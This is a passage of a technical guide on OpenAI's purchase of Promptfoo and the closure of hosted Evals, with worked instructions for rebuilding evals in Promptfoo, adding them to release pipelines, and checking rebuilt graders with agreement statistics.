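| Own code | Only if the team builds it | Wherever the team chooses | Only if the team builds it | Staff time |

### How OpenAI came to own Promptfoo

Ian Webster began Promptfoo as a spare-time project while he led Discord's language model engineering team. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he had found that ordinary security scanners could not catch the ways AI applications fail, such as a chatbot promising a customer something it has no authority to offer.

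In 2024 Webster turned the project into a company with Michael D'Angelo, a former head of AI at the identity-checking firm Smile Identity. They raised about $23.4 million in two rounds. The company increasingly focused on red teaming, attacking an application to find its weaknesses. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that by March 2026 more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 used it each month.

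OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, a platform it had launched a month earlier for large companies that run AI agents. Most of the announcement is about security, such as detecting data leaks and tool misuse. OpenAI may therefore put more effort into red teaming than into the everyday tests that former users of hosted Evals need.

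OpenAI and the founders both promised to continue the open-source project. The founders added that it would go on supporting many suppliers and models.

So far they have kept the promise. The project's page now states that Promptfoo is part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence. A copy of the page from after the purchase showed 8,187 commits, and a later copy shows 8,699. Cankurt's profile *Promptfoo*, updated on 6 November, still lists Anthropic, Google and other rivals among the supported suppliers. According to the profile, version 0.121.11 added an outside supplier, Quiverai. The same version added support for GPT Image 2, which OpenAI released in late April, so Promptfoo was still adding outside suppliers after the deal.

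This record covers less than a year, and counts of code changes don't show which parts of the tool get the most attention. DEV.co counted 403 open issues in July. That is not unusual for a popular project, but it means a small team shouldn't expect quick help with an obscure fault.

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially, provided they keep the copyright and licence notice. If OpenAI stopped maintaining the code or published future versions on different terms, users could continue from the last MIT-licensed version. They would then have to maintain it themselves, and support for new models would fall behind first.

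### Comparing suppliers with a tool that one of them owns

Many teams run evals to decide whose model to buy, and OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, the tool it recommends for running them. Sacra's analyst note *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* describes the risk as "procurement trust, not product compatibility". Promptfoo still works with rival models, but a large company that buys from several suppliers may prefer a testing firm that none of them owns.

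Promptfoo's code is open and runs locally, which should ease fears of rigged scores. If it marked Anthropic's answers down in an exact-match test, anyone could find the reason in the code or expose the problem by comparing the strings themselves. Subtler favouritism is more plausible. OpenAI could be slow to support a rival's new model, set its own models as the default judges or reserve the best features for Frontier. A team can choose the judge explicitly, and for an important purchase it can check the results by scoring a sample of answers in a second tool.

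Moving from hosted Evals to Promptfoo also makes users less dependent on OpenAI. The old service compared OpenAI's models with Google's and Anthropic's on OpenAI's servers, and customers could not inspect its code. OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo is therefore a weak reason for most of them to avoid it. The ownership matters more to a company that has to show an auditor or a purchasing department that its comparison was independent.

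### Why OpenAI closed hosted Evals

OpenAI gave no reason for the shutdown in its changelog, closure notice or migration guide. It calls Promptfoo "more flexible" and stresses that tests can be kept alongside the application's code. These advantages explain the recommendation, but OpenAI could have recommended Promptfoo and still kept the hosted service.

OpenAI has been more open about its reasons for other retirements. In its list of retired products, it says it retired one group of older models because their use was declining, and another to improve reliability and simplify choices. It retired the Assistants API because it was moving the features to the newer Responses API.

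OpenAI announced the closure 86 days after the Promptfoo deal, when it was about to have two products for the same job. The timing suggests that the purchase played a part, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Developers on OpenAI's forum have offered a broader interpretation, that OpenAI is making customers store in their own code what it used to store for them. In a thread about prompt objects, a member called Analystfirst wrote that OpenAI "hasn't really explained it", but that the products it was closing were all hosted dashboard tools. OpenAI's wider closures only partly support this interpretation.

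| Product | Notice given | Closing date | Notice in days | Where the customer's work goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 365 | OpenAI's newer Responses and Conversations APIs |
| Videos API | 24 March 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 184 | No replacement listed |
| New self-serve fine-tuning jobs | 7 May 2026 | 6 January 2027 | 244 for active customers | Existing models stay with OpenAI until it retires the base models |
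| Hosted Evals | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 180 | Promptfoo files |
| Prompt objects | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 180 | The customer's code |
| Agent Builder | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 180 | The customer's code, or agents in ChatGPT |

Prompt objects and hosted Evals fit the forum's interpretation well. The Assistants API fits it badly, because OpenAI can still store long conversations through the Conversations API. OpenAI is also withdrawing fine-tuning, but customers are not moving their models to their own systems.

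OpenAI has also begun hosting new services, releasing the Agents API in public beta on 10 September. With it, OpenAI manages an agent's sessions, keeps them available for later work and can provide the sandbox in which the agent acts. In October it added scheduled tasks. OpenAI therefore still stores plenty of customers' state. This better fits a narrower interpretation, that OpenAI has closed the dashboard tools where developers wrote and kept prompts, tests and workflows while it expands the paid service of running agents.

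### How much notice to expect

OpenAI's six-month minimum notice applies only to generally available models. Specialised variants get at least three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. Products like Evals have no minimum, even though OpenAI had declared the newest Evals features generally available in October 2025. It announced their closure eight months later.

Even the published minimum notice periods may offer less protection than they seem to. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January, only three months later. That is half the notice it promises, unless it counts these models as specialised variants or had safety or compliance reasons. A team that depends on any hosted OpenAI feature should therefore be ready to leave within about three months.

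The fine-tuning restrictions were more abrupt for newcomers, who got no notice. Waiting to adopt a hosted feature is risky because OpenAI may close it to newcomers well before existing customers lose access.

### A choice for three kinds of team

A solo developer should usually choose Promptfoo. It is free, OpenAI's migration guide covers it, and the tests are ordinary files that no supplier can switch off. For a handful of exact-match tests, a script like the one above is just as good. The developer can move to Promptfoo once the tests need retries, a results page or a model judge.

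A product team whose reviewers don't program should try Langfuse first, and compare it with Braintrust or LangSmith if the budget allows. The best trial is to have one of the reviewers rate 20 answers and correct one test case without a developer's help. If reviewers only need to supply questions and expected answers, Promptfoo with a shared spreadsheet may be enough. The team can also use Langfuse and Promptfoo together, since Langfuse has no equivalent of Promptfoo's red teaming.

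A regulated company should first establish where its data may go. If it needs a lasting record of who tested what, it can run Langfuse on its own servers. If files in its code repository satisfy the auditors, it can use a fixed version of Promptfoo with cloud sharing switched off. Inspect is worth trying for agents that can do serious damage, and it also suits a company that wants a tool no model supplier owns. In every case, the company needs a suitable contract with each supplier whose model it tests or uses as a judge, or it must run those models itself.

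## Rebuilding an eval in Promptfoo

To move an eval to Promptfoo, a developer copies its parts by hand into a text file. OpenAI's migration guide lists four parts to recreate: the prompts, the providers (the models or applications under test), the test cases and the assertions. The support-ticket eval is small enough to convert completely.

Promptfoo runs on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives Node.js 22.22.0 as the minimum version and recommends version 24. After installing Node.js, the developer installs Promptfoo with `npm install -g promptfoo` and stores an OpenAI API key in the environment variable `OPENAI_API_KEY`.

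### The ticket eval as a Promptfoo file

Promptfoo looks for a file called `promptfooconfig.yaml` in the current folder. For the ticket eval, it contains:

```yaml
description: IT ticket classification

prompts:
  - "{{ticket_text}}"

providers:
  - id: openai:gpt-6-astra
    config:
      instructions: >-
        You are an expert in categorizing IT support tickets.
        Sort the ticket into Hardware, Software or Other.
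        Respond with only one of those words.
      reasoning:
        effort: low
      max_output_tokens: 2048

defaultTest:
  assert:
    - type: equals
      value: "{{correct_label}}"

tests:
  - vars:
      ticket_text: "My monitor won't turn on!"
      correct_label: Hardware
  - vars:
      ticket_text: "I'm in vim and I can't quit!"
      correct_label: Software
  - vars:
      ticket_text: "Best restaurants in Cleveland?"
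      correct_label: Other
```

The instructions here are slightly shorter than OpenAI's. In a real migration, the team should copy its prompt word for word, since any edit can change the answers.

| Line | What it does | Counterpart in hosted Evals |
|---|---|---|
| `description` | Labels the eval in the results | The eval's name |
| `prompts` | Sets the user message, with a placeholder for the ticket | The user message containing `{{ item.ticket_text }}` |
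| `providers`, `id` | Chooses the API and the model | The run's `type` and `model` |
| `config` | Groups the settings for this model | The run's prompt and sampling settings |
| `instructions` | Tells the model how to sort tickets | The developer message |
| `reasoning`, `effort` | Sets how much the model reasons before it answers | `reasoning_effort` |
| `max_output_tokens` | Limits the length of the output, including hidden reasoning | The run's token limit, if it had one |
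| `defaultTest`, `assert` | Applies the assertion below it to every test case | `testing_criteria` |
| `type: equals` | Requires an exact match | `string_check` with `eq` |
| `value` | Gives the expected answer | `reference` |
| `tests`, `vars` | Lists the test cases and the variables in each | The `item` objects in the JSONL file |

The variables lose their `item.` prefix, so `{{ item.ticket_text }}` becomes `{{ticket_text}}`. `{{ sample.output_text }}` needs no replacement because Promptfoo applies every assertion to the model's output automatically. The placeholders need quotation marks around them because YAML, the file's format, otherwise treats curly braces as the start of a data structure.

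Hosted Evals used a schema to require both fields in every test case. This Promptfoo file has no equivalent, so a missing field leaves a gap in the prompt or the expected answer.

The provider entry needs the most care. According to Promptfoo's guide to testing OpenAI's models, *OpenAI*, names such as `openai:gpt-6-astra` use the Responses API by default. If the old run had the type `completions`, the matching entry is `openai:chat:gpt-6-astra`, which uses the Chat Completions API. Some setting names change too.

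Promptfoo drops `temperature` for GPT-6 Astra, which does not accept it, so a value carried over from an old eval will have no effect. For older models that don't reason, Promptfoo sets the temperature to 0 and limits the output to 1,024 tokens unless the file gives other values. An old run that left both settings blank may therefore have produced more varied or longer answers. Adding `omitDefaults: true` removes these defaults.

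The old model is best for the first run, if OpenAI still offers it. With a different model, the team cannot tell whether a changed score comes from the new tool or the new model. The team can then try a cheaper model by adding a second entry under `providers`. GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much per token as Astra and may be good enough for sorting tickets.

Teams that want to compare several versions of the instructions should move them out of the provider entry. They can create one JSON prompt file per version, containing both the developer and user messages, and list the files under `prompts`.

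### Converting a larger test file

Typing test cases into the configuration is practical for three tickets but not for 300. This script converts the old JSONL file into a spreadsheet file:

```python
import csv
import json

with open("tickets.jsonl", encoding="utf-8") as source, \
     open("tickets.csv", "w", newline="", encoding="utf-8") as target:
    writer = csv.DictWriter(target, ["ticket_text", "correct_label"])
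    writer.writeheader()
    for line in source:
        if line.strip():
            writer.writerow(json.loads(line)["item"])
```

The `tests` block then shrinks to one line, `tests: file://tickets.csv`. Each column heading becomes a variable name, and the assertion under `defaultTest` still applies to every row.

If the team writes its test cases directly in YAML, Promptfoo by default turns a variable that contains a list into one test case per value. A ticket with three tags would become three tests. Setting the environment variable `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_VAR_EXPANSION` to `true` prevents this.

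### Which assertion replaces each grader

The four string checks have exact equivalents, listed in Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics*. Most other graders have a near match whose scores may differ.

| OpenAI grader | Promptfoo assertion | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `string_check`: `eq` | `equals` | Exact | None |
| `string_check`: `ne` | `not-equals` | Exact | None |
| `string_check`: `like` | `contains` | Exact | None |
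| `string_check`: `ilike` | `icontains` | Exact | None |
| `text_similarity`: `cosine` | `similar` | Approximate | Same default embedding model; passes at 0.75 unless set |
| `text_similarity`: `fuzzy_match` | `levenshtein` | Approximate | Counts edits instead of giving a score from 0 to 1 |
| `text_similarity`: `bleu`, `gleu` | `bleu`, `gleu` | Approximate | Passes at 0.5 unless set |
| `text_similarity`: `meteor` | `meteor` | Approximate | Needs an extra package, `natural` |
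| `text_similarity`: `rouge_1` | `rouge-n` | Approximate | Passes at 0.75 unless set |
| `text_similarity`: `rouge_2` to `rouge_5` | `python` | Custom code | No ready-made equivalent |
| `text_similarity`: `rouge_l` | `rouge-l` | Approximate | Ignores the order of whole sentences |
| `score_model` | `llm-rubric` | Approximate | Different judge prompt and pass rule |
| `label_model` | `llm-rubric` | Approximate | The rubric has to state which labels pass |
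| `python` | `python` | Custom code | Different function name and inputs |
| `multi` (fine-tuning only) | `python` | Custom code | The developer writes the formula |

Old thresholds usually work as starting points, except for those from `fuzzy_match`. In a `levenshtein` assertion, the threshold is the maximum number of edits allowed. If the old grader passed names that scored at least 0.9, copying over `threshold: 0.9` would reject any name with even one wrong letter.

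The `rouge-n` assertion has no option for setting the length of the word sequences it compares, despite the "n" in its name. In an example from Promptfoo's documentation, "brown fox quick the" scores 1.00 against "the quick brown fox", which shows that the assertion counts single words. The phrases share all four words but only one of three word pairs, so a metric based on pairs would score about 0.33.

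Model judges need two extra settings, a threshold and a named judge. In Promptfoo's format, OpenAI's sample scoring model looks like this, with the same pass threshold:

```yaml
defaultTest:
  options:
    provider: openai:gpt-6-sol
  assert:
    - type: llm-rubric
      threshold: 0.5
      value: >-
        Give 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if it is
        similar in meaning and 0 otherwise.
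        Reference: {{reference_answer}}
```

The `provider` under `options` is the judge, not the model under test. The threshold matters because the judge can return both a score and its own pass or fail verdict. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* explains that an answer with a score of 0 passes if the judge marks it as a pass and the file sets no threshold. With a threshold, the score must reach it, and the answer still fails if the judge explicitly fails it. The judge could thus fail an answer that it scored at 0.5, which OpenAI's grader would have passed. To rely on the score alone, the developer can replace the judge's prompt through the `rubricPrompt` setting and ask only for a score and a reason.

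Python graders usually need only a short adapter. Promptfoo looks for a function called `get_assert`, which the developer can add to the file that contains the old `grade` function:

```python
def get_assert(output, context):
    return grade({"output_text": output}, context["vars"])
```

The assertion then has the type `python` and the value `file://grader.py`. It should also have the old pass threshold, because without one Promptfoo passes any score above 0. If the old grader read tool calls or structured JSON from `sample`, the adapter has to supply those too. The code now runs on the team's own machine, so the team must install the packages it uses, and OpenAI's limits on time, memory and network access no longer apply.

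### Validate, run and view

Three commands check the file, run the eval and open the results:

```bash
promptfoo validate config -c promptfooconfig.yaml
promptfoo eval -c promptfooconfig.yaml --no-cache -o results.json
promptfoo view
```

The first command reads the configuration and the test cases and reports structural errors, such as a missing required field. A misspelt variable name can still be valid YAML, so a file that passes validation may not test what its author intended.

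The second command fills in the prompt for each test case, sends it to the model and applies the assertions. The ticket eval makes three requests, one for each ticket. With two prompts and three models, it would make 18. Promptfoo prints a table of results, writes `results.json` and saves a record in the `.promptfoo` folder in the user's home directory. A developer can add `--filter-failing results.json` to the command to rerun only the tests that failed.

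The third command opens the saved record in a browser. It shows the outputs and the verdict on each without calling the model again.

The `--no-cache` option forces Promptfoo to request new answers. By default, Promptfoo stores successful answers for 14 days and reuses them when a request looks the same. Promptfoo's *Caching* lists what it compares: the provider, the prompt, the provider's settings and, in some cases, the test variables. Editing the prompt therefore produces a new answer, but if OpenAI has updated a model without renaming it, or the team has changed the code of an application that Promptfoo calls, the eval could pass using answers from the old version.

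The cache is useful while a developer is editing assertions, because Promptfoo can apply the edited assertions to the same answers without the developer paying for them again. A release check should always use `--no-cache`.

### Turning the eval into a release check

A release pipeline can use the exit code of `promptfoo eval` to decide whether to continue. Promptfoo's *Command line* lists 100 for failed tests and 1 for other errors, such as a broken configuration. 0 means success, as usual for command-line programs. By default, a single failed test produces code 100. The environment variable `PROMPTFOO_PASS_RATE_THRESHOLD` lowers the required pass rate, and `PROMPTFOO_FAILED_TEST_EXIT_CODE` replaces the 100 with another number. Setting that number to 0 would disable the check for failed tests.

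This workflow runs the eval on every proposed code change in GitHub:

```yaml
name: Ticket eval
on: pull_request

jobs:
  ticket-eval:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Fetch the code
        uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - name: Install Node.js
        uses: actions/setup-node@v4
        with:
          node-version: 24
      - name: Test the ticket classifier
        env:
          OPENAI_API_KEY: ${{ secrets.OPENAI_API_KEY }}
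          PROMPTFOO_PASS_RATE_THRESHOLD: '90'
        run: |
          npx promptfoo@latest eval --no-cache -o results.json
          python3 check_results.py
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v4
        if: always()
        with:
          name: eval-results
          path: results.json
```

The API key comes from GitHub's encrypted secrets, so it never appears in the repository. A model judge from another company needs its own key. The last step saves the results file even if the eval fails, since that is when someone will want to read it. A failed job blocks the change only if the repository's rules require this check to pass.

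With `latest`, GitHub downloads the newest version of Promptfoo each time the check runs. Once the check works, the team should replace `latest` with a fixed version number, because an update could change how Promptfoo scores answers.

Promptfoo's own sample workflow differs in three ways. It runs only when someone changes the prompts or the configuration, so a fault elsewhere in the application would not trigger it. The action in Promptfoo's *Testing Prompts with GitHub Actions* has a similar restriction. The sample also keeps the cache between runs and uses `--share`, which uploads the results to create a link. Teams with confidential test data should omit `--share`. They can also remove outputs and test variables from the results by setting `PROMPTFOO_STRIP_RESPONSE_OUTPUT` and `PROMPTFOO_STRIP_TEST_VARS` to `true`, but the results file is then little help in diagnosing a failure.

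### A 90 per cent threshold on 50 test cases

Suppose the ticket eval has grown to 50 cases and the team requires 90 per cent to pass. At least 45 answers must then be right. The calculation is less obvious when some requests fail for technical reasons, because Promptfoo counts these as errors rather than failures.

| Passed | Failed | Errors | Passed ÷ (passed + failed) | Passed ÷ 50 | Right decision |
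|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 3 | 0 | 94% | 94% | Approve |
| 44 | 6 | 0 | 88% | 88% | Block |
| 38 | 2 | 10 | 95% | 76% | Block |

One of Promptfoo's sample scripts uses the formula in the fourth column and would approve the last run, in which a fifth of the tests produced no answer. The file `check_results.py` in the workflow above avoids this by comparing the counts with fixed numbers, as in the repair described earlier for tests that never ran:

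```python
import json

EXPECTED = 50
MINIMUM = 45

with open("results.json", encoding="utf-8") as file:
    stats = json.load(file)["results"]["stats"]

total = stats["successes"] + stats["failures"] + stats["errors"]
if total != EXPECTED or stats["errors"] > 0 or stats["successes"] < MINIMUM:
    raise SystemExit(1)
```

This script blocks the release after any error, but Promptfoo first retries a failed request to OpenAI up to four times by default. If the errors come from rate limits, adding `-j 1` to the eval command makes Promptfoo send one request at a time instead of four.

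The threshold should be somewhat below the application's normal pass rate, because the answers vary from run to run. If each case independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a 90 per cent threshold wrongly blocks about 4 per cent of runs. If the normal rate is 90 per cent, it wrongly blocks about 38 per cent. A version whose pass rate has fallen to 80 per cent would still pass about 5 per cent of the time.

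A pass rate also counts all failures equally. With 50 cases and a 90 per cent threshold, a release could go ahead even if an agent made a payment without permission in one of them. Tests for failures this serious belong in a second configuration file, with the threshold left at 100 per cent. The test that is meant to fail also needs its own file, and the pipeline should expect exit code 100 from it, because code 1 would mean that something else had broken.

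### Tools, agents and custom endpoints

OpenAI warns that workflows with tools, agents or custom providers may need extra setup. A prompt copied from the old eval does not include the functions the model could call or the program that ran them.

For a model that uses tools, the developer copies the tool definitions into `tools` in the provider's configuration. The model can then call a tool, but Promptfoo runs it only if the developer also supplies a local function through `functionToolCallbacks`. Without that function, the eval can still use `is-valid-openai-tools-call` to check the call's format and `tool-call-f1` to compare the tools the model called with those it should have called.

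The F1 score combines two measures, the share of called tools that were correct (precision) and the share of expected tools that the model called (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a user asks for the weather and a flight but the model calls only the weather tool, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The assertion requires an F1 of 1 unless the developer sets a lower threshold. It compares only tool names, so a model can book a flight to the wrong city and still score 1.

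Promptfoo's trajectory assertions, the nearest replacement for OpenAI's trace grading, use a trace to check the steps an agent takes between the question and the answer. For example, `trajectory:tool-sequence` can require an agent to look up an order before it writes a reply, and `trajectory:tool-args-match` can check that it looked up the right order number. The developer has to enable tracing and make sure the agent records its tool calls. A check on how long certain steps took, or how many had errors, should also have a `trace-span-count` assertion with a minimum of 1, so that the test fails if the trace contains no such steps.

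A custom endpoint that follows OpenAI's API format needs only an address and a key:

```yaml
providers:
  - id: openai:chat:ticket-model
    config:
      apiKeyEnvar: COMPANY_MODEL_KEY
      apiBaseUrl: https://models.example.com/v1
```

The address stops at `/v1` because Promptfoo adds the rest of the path. `COMPANY_MODEL_KEY` is the name of the environment variable that contains the key. These settings do not apply to a model judge, so a team that wants to keep all its data on its own endpoint must configure the judge separately.

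### Testing the application itself

The converted ticket eval contains its own copy of the prompt. If a programmer later changes the prompt in the application and forgets the copy, the eval will keep testing the old one. A custom provider avoids this by calling the application directly. For a Python application with a function called `classify_ticket`, the file `ticket_provider.py` could be:

```python
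from ticket_app import classify_ticket

def call_api(prompt, options, context):
    try:
        ticket = context["vars"]["ticket_text"]
        return {"output": classify_ticket(ticket)}
    except Exception as error:
        return {"output": "", "error": str(error)}
```

In the configuration, this replaces the whole `providers` block:

```yaml
providers:
  - file://ticket_provider.py
```

The test cases and assertions stay the same, but the application now supplies the instructions, the model and its settings. The eval also covers the code around the model, such as a step that removes a full stop from the answer. The function needs to return the error instead of a default answer. If it returned "Other" whenever the application crashed, the Cleveland test would pass.

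Promptfoo's *Python Provider* notes that Promptfoo loads the script once and keeps it running between test cases. An application that stores the conversation in a global variable could carry information from one ticket into the next, so the function should start a new session for each test case. The application may also take real actions, such as sending emails or changing records, so it should run with test accounts.

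A JavaScript application needs a similar file with a `callApi` method, as in Promptfoo's *Javascript Provider*. Promptfoo can also send test cases to an application's web address.

Testing the model directly is still useful for comparing models or prompts quickly, but a release check should usually call the application.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers "Hardware." with a full stop | `equals` fails although the category is right | Decide whether the application accepts the full stop |
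| The prompt has `{{ticket}}` but the variable is `ticket_text` | The model receives an empty message and asks for the ticket or guesses | Read the completed prompt in the results |
| The assertion has a misspelt variable | `equals` compares every answer with empty text and fails | Correct the name and rerun |
| The file does not name a judge | Scores differ between a laptop and the release pipeline, or the judge reports a missing key | Set `defaultTest.options.provider` |
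| The file calls a retired model | Every test has an error, and none has a wrong answer | Choose a current model for the provider or judge |
| The output limit is too low for a reasoning model | The answer is empty or cut off | Raise `max_output_tokens` |
| The `natural` package is missing | Every `meteor` assertion fails with a score of 0 | Install the package |

The full stop is a fault if the next program accepts only the word "Hardware". If the application removes punctuation first, the eval should do the same. It can either call the application or use Promptfoo's `transform` setting, which changes the output before the assertions run. Replacing `equals` with `icontains` is riskier, because the answer "Software, not Hardware" would pass as Hardware.

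A misspelt variable is easy to miss when some tests still pass. A model that receives no ticket may well answer "Other", which is the right label for the Cleveland question, so that test would pass. The custom provider above is safer if someone renames the column in the test file, because Python raises an error when `ticket_text` is missing.

If no judge is set, Promptfoo selects one based on the API keys it finds, which makes scores inconsistent. A developer with an Anthropic key may get a different judge from a pipeline that has only an OpenAI key. If the file sets the model under test through `defaultTest.provider`, that model also judges its own answers unless the developer names another judge.

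Promptfoo's cache can hide a model's retirement for up to two weeks. GPT-5 leaves OpenAI's API on 11 December 2026, but an eval that cached its answers on 10 December could keep passing until 24 December unless it is run with `--no-cache`. Developers should also check the model names in examples they copy, because some in Promptfoo's documentation still call GPT-5 or GPT-4.1.

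## Checking that the new scores can be trusted

A rebuilt eval can produce a different pass rate even if the application hasn't changed. OpenAI warns in its migration guide that similarity scores may differ between systems. It tells developers to validate every recreated grader, especially a model judge, before using it to decide whether a change has made the application worse.

If the new scores differ from the old ones, there are four likely causes. A similarity assertion may measure closeness differently from the old grader. A model judge may have new instructions or be a different model. The application's model may run with different sampling settings, because Promptfoo fills in some values that the old run left blank. Scores also vary by chance, since a language model often answers the same question differently the second time, and a judge may score the same answer differently.

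Exact-match graders need the least checking. Promptfoo's four string assertions should reproduce every old result on the same outputs, so even one disagreement points to a conversion mistake, such as a space lost in copying to a spreadsheet. Similarity measures and model judges won't match the old results as closely, so the team has to decide how much difference it can accept.

### Scoring old outputs with new assertions

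Comparing the last hosted score with the first Promptfoo score doesn't show which of the four causes changed the result. A team that saved its outputs can separate the causes by running the new assertions on the exact text the old graders scored. Promptfoo's echo provider stands in for a model and returns whatever text it receives. It makes no API calls, according to Promptfoo's *Echo Provider*, but model judges and embedding-based assertions still do, and those calls cost money.

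Suppose the help desk from the ticket example also uses a model to draft replies, and a scoring model in hosted Evals used to grade them. The file `saved_outputs.yaml` could begin like this:

```yaml
prompts:
  - "{{saved_output}}"

providers:
  - echo

defaultTest:
  options:
    provider: openai:gpt-6-sol
  assert:
    - type: llm-rubric
      threshold: 0.5
      value: >-
        Give 1 if the reply solves the problem in the ticket, 0.5 if it
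        gives a useful first step and 0 otherwise.
        Ticket: {{ticket_text}}

tests:
  - metadata:
      old_verdict: pass
    vars:
      ticket_text: "My monitor won't turn on!"
      saved_output: "Check the power cable at both ends."
```

Each saved reply becomes one entry under `tests`. The old verdict goes under `metadata`, so it appears in the results but the judge never sees it. Two commands then score the replies and count how often the old and new verdicts match:

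```bash
promptfoo eval -c saved_outputs.yaml --no-cache -o comparison.json
jq -r '.results.results[] | [.metadata.old_verdict, (if .success then "pass" else "fail" end)] | @tsv' comparison.json | sort | uniq -c
```

The second command uses jq, a free program for reading JSON files. Before trusting the counts, the team should read the reasons for the failures, because Promptfoo also records a failure when it can't reach the judge or the judge returns an unreadable answer. The team should also check that the echoed text matches the saved text. Promptfoo fills in placeholders before passing the prompt to the echo provider, so a reply that contains double curly braces might change.

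With the grader's effect known, the team can add the other changes one at a time. The pass rates in this table are invented:

| Outputs | Grader | Pass rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved replies | Old | 82% | |
| Saved replies | New | 78% | Grader |
| New replies from the old model | New | 79% | Sampling settings and chance |
| New replies from the new model | New | 83% | Model |

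The new grader is stricter and the new model may be better, but a team that saw only the first and last rows would conclude that almost nothing had changed. With 200 test cases, the one-point step in the third row could easily be due to chance, and even the four-point gain in the last row needs a few more runs to confirm. The third row requires the old model, so the team has to run it before that model is retired.

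### An invented example with 200 saved outputs

The step from 82 to 78 per cent comes from these counts, also invented:

| | New grader passes | New grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader passes | 150 | 14 | 164 |
| Old grader fails | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The graders agree on 180 of the 200 replies (150 + 30), or 90 per cent. The old grader passed 164 replies (82 per cent), and the new one passed 156 (78 per cent).

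Agreement of 90 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because two graders that pass most replies will often agree by luck. A broken grader that passed everything would agree with the old one on 82 per cent of these replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, given how often each grader passes a reply:

pₑ = 0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.679

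κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.679) ÷ (1 − 0.679) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The grader that passed everything would score 0. At 0.69, the new grader picks out many of the same bad replies as the old one, but you can't tell from kappa which grader is right when they disagree. Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad replies, so it isn't a reliable way to rank two evals.

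The exact McNemar test checks whether one grader is stricter than the other. It uses only the 20 disagreements. If the graders were equally strict, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the test calculates how often 20 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6:

```python
from math import comb

p = 2 * sum(comb(20, k) for k in range(7)) / 2**20
```

The result is about 0.12. Equally strict graders would produce a split this uneven in roughly one comparison in eight, so the evidence that the new grader is stricter is weak. This doesn't prove that the two are equally strict, because an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference in pass rates runs from about zero to 8 percentage points. The same proportions in 2,000 replies would leave almost no doubt that the new grader was stricter.

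The test also doesn't measure how often the graders agree. If they disagreed on 120 of the 200 replies, 60 in each direction, the pass rates would be identical and the p-value would be 1, but the new grader would be useless as a replacement.

The four-point difference can matter for a release check whether or not it is statistically significant. If the required pass rate is 80 per cent, these 200 replies would pass the check with the old grader and fail it with the new one.

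The counts alone don't show why the graders disagreed, so someone who knows the subject should read all 20 disagreements without seeing which grader passed which reply. If the 14 replies that only the old grader passed all advise users to switch off their antivirus software, the old grader was passing bad advice and the new one is an improvement. If all 14 are in German, the new grader may be failing good replies because of the language. If they have nothing in common, the graders most likely differ because of noise in borderline cases.

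A few of the agreements deserve a look too, perhaps ten from each group, since both graders can be wrong about the same reply.

### Labelling a sample when no old results survive

A team without saved outputs can't find out how the old grader would have scored the application today. It can still check whether the new grader agrees with people, which matters more, and start a new series of scores from there.

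Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* recommends collecting 30 to 50 varied examples with human labels and splitting them into a development set, used to tune the judge's instructions, and a holdout set, which is not used for tuning. The team revises the instructions until the judge agrees with the human labels on more than 90 per cent of the development set, then checks that agreement on the holdout set is not much lower.

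That is a sensible start, but the 90 per cent target can be too easy to meet. If 37 of 40 examples are good answers, a judge that passes everything reaches 92.5 per cent. The set needs plenty of bad answers, and a team with a reliable application will have to find them in old complaints or write them. The set's pass rate will then no longer resemble the application's real pass rate, so the team should not report it as such.

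The target can also be too hard to reach. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications written by AI agents, two people independently checked 28 model responses against 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6 per cent. We can hardly expect a judge to do better than that. People agree more closely on some other tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967.

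It helps to have two people label at least part of the sample separately before anyone sees the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, the criterion needs clearer wording before the judge's prompt is changed. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, instead starts with one principal expert in the subject, whose verdicts become the standard. This is quicker and keeps the standard consistent, but having a second person label 20 or 30 examples is still worth the time, because one person's labels cannot show how much of the judge's error comes from ambiguity in the task.

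### Why a similarity threshold cannot move between measures

Similarity scores often run from 0 to 1, which makes a threshold of 0.8 look portable. Take the reference answer "The sky is blue." and the output "The sky is yellow." LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications that search documents, uses this pair to demonstrate embeddings and reports a cosine similarity of about 0.92. The other values in the table follow from the two sentences:

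| Measure | Result | With a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Character overlap: basic ratio in rapidfuzz | 0.76 | Fail |
| Character edits: `levenshtein` | 5 edits | Fail, because fewer than one edit is allowed |
| Shared words: ROUGE-1 | 0.75 | Fail |
| Shared word pairs: ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | Fail |
| Embeddings: cosine similarity | 0.92 | Pass |
| Embeddings: Euclidean distance | 0.41 | Pass, because 0.8 is the maximum distance |

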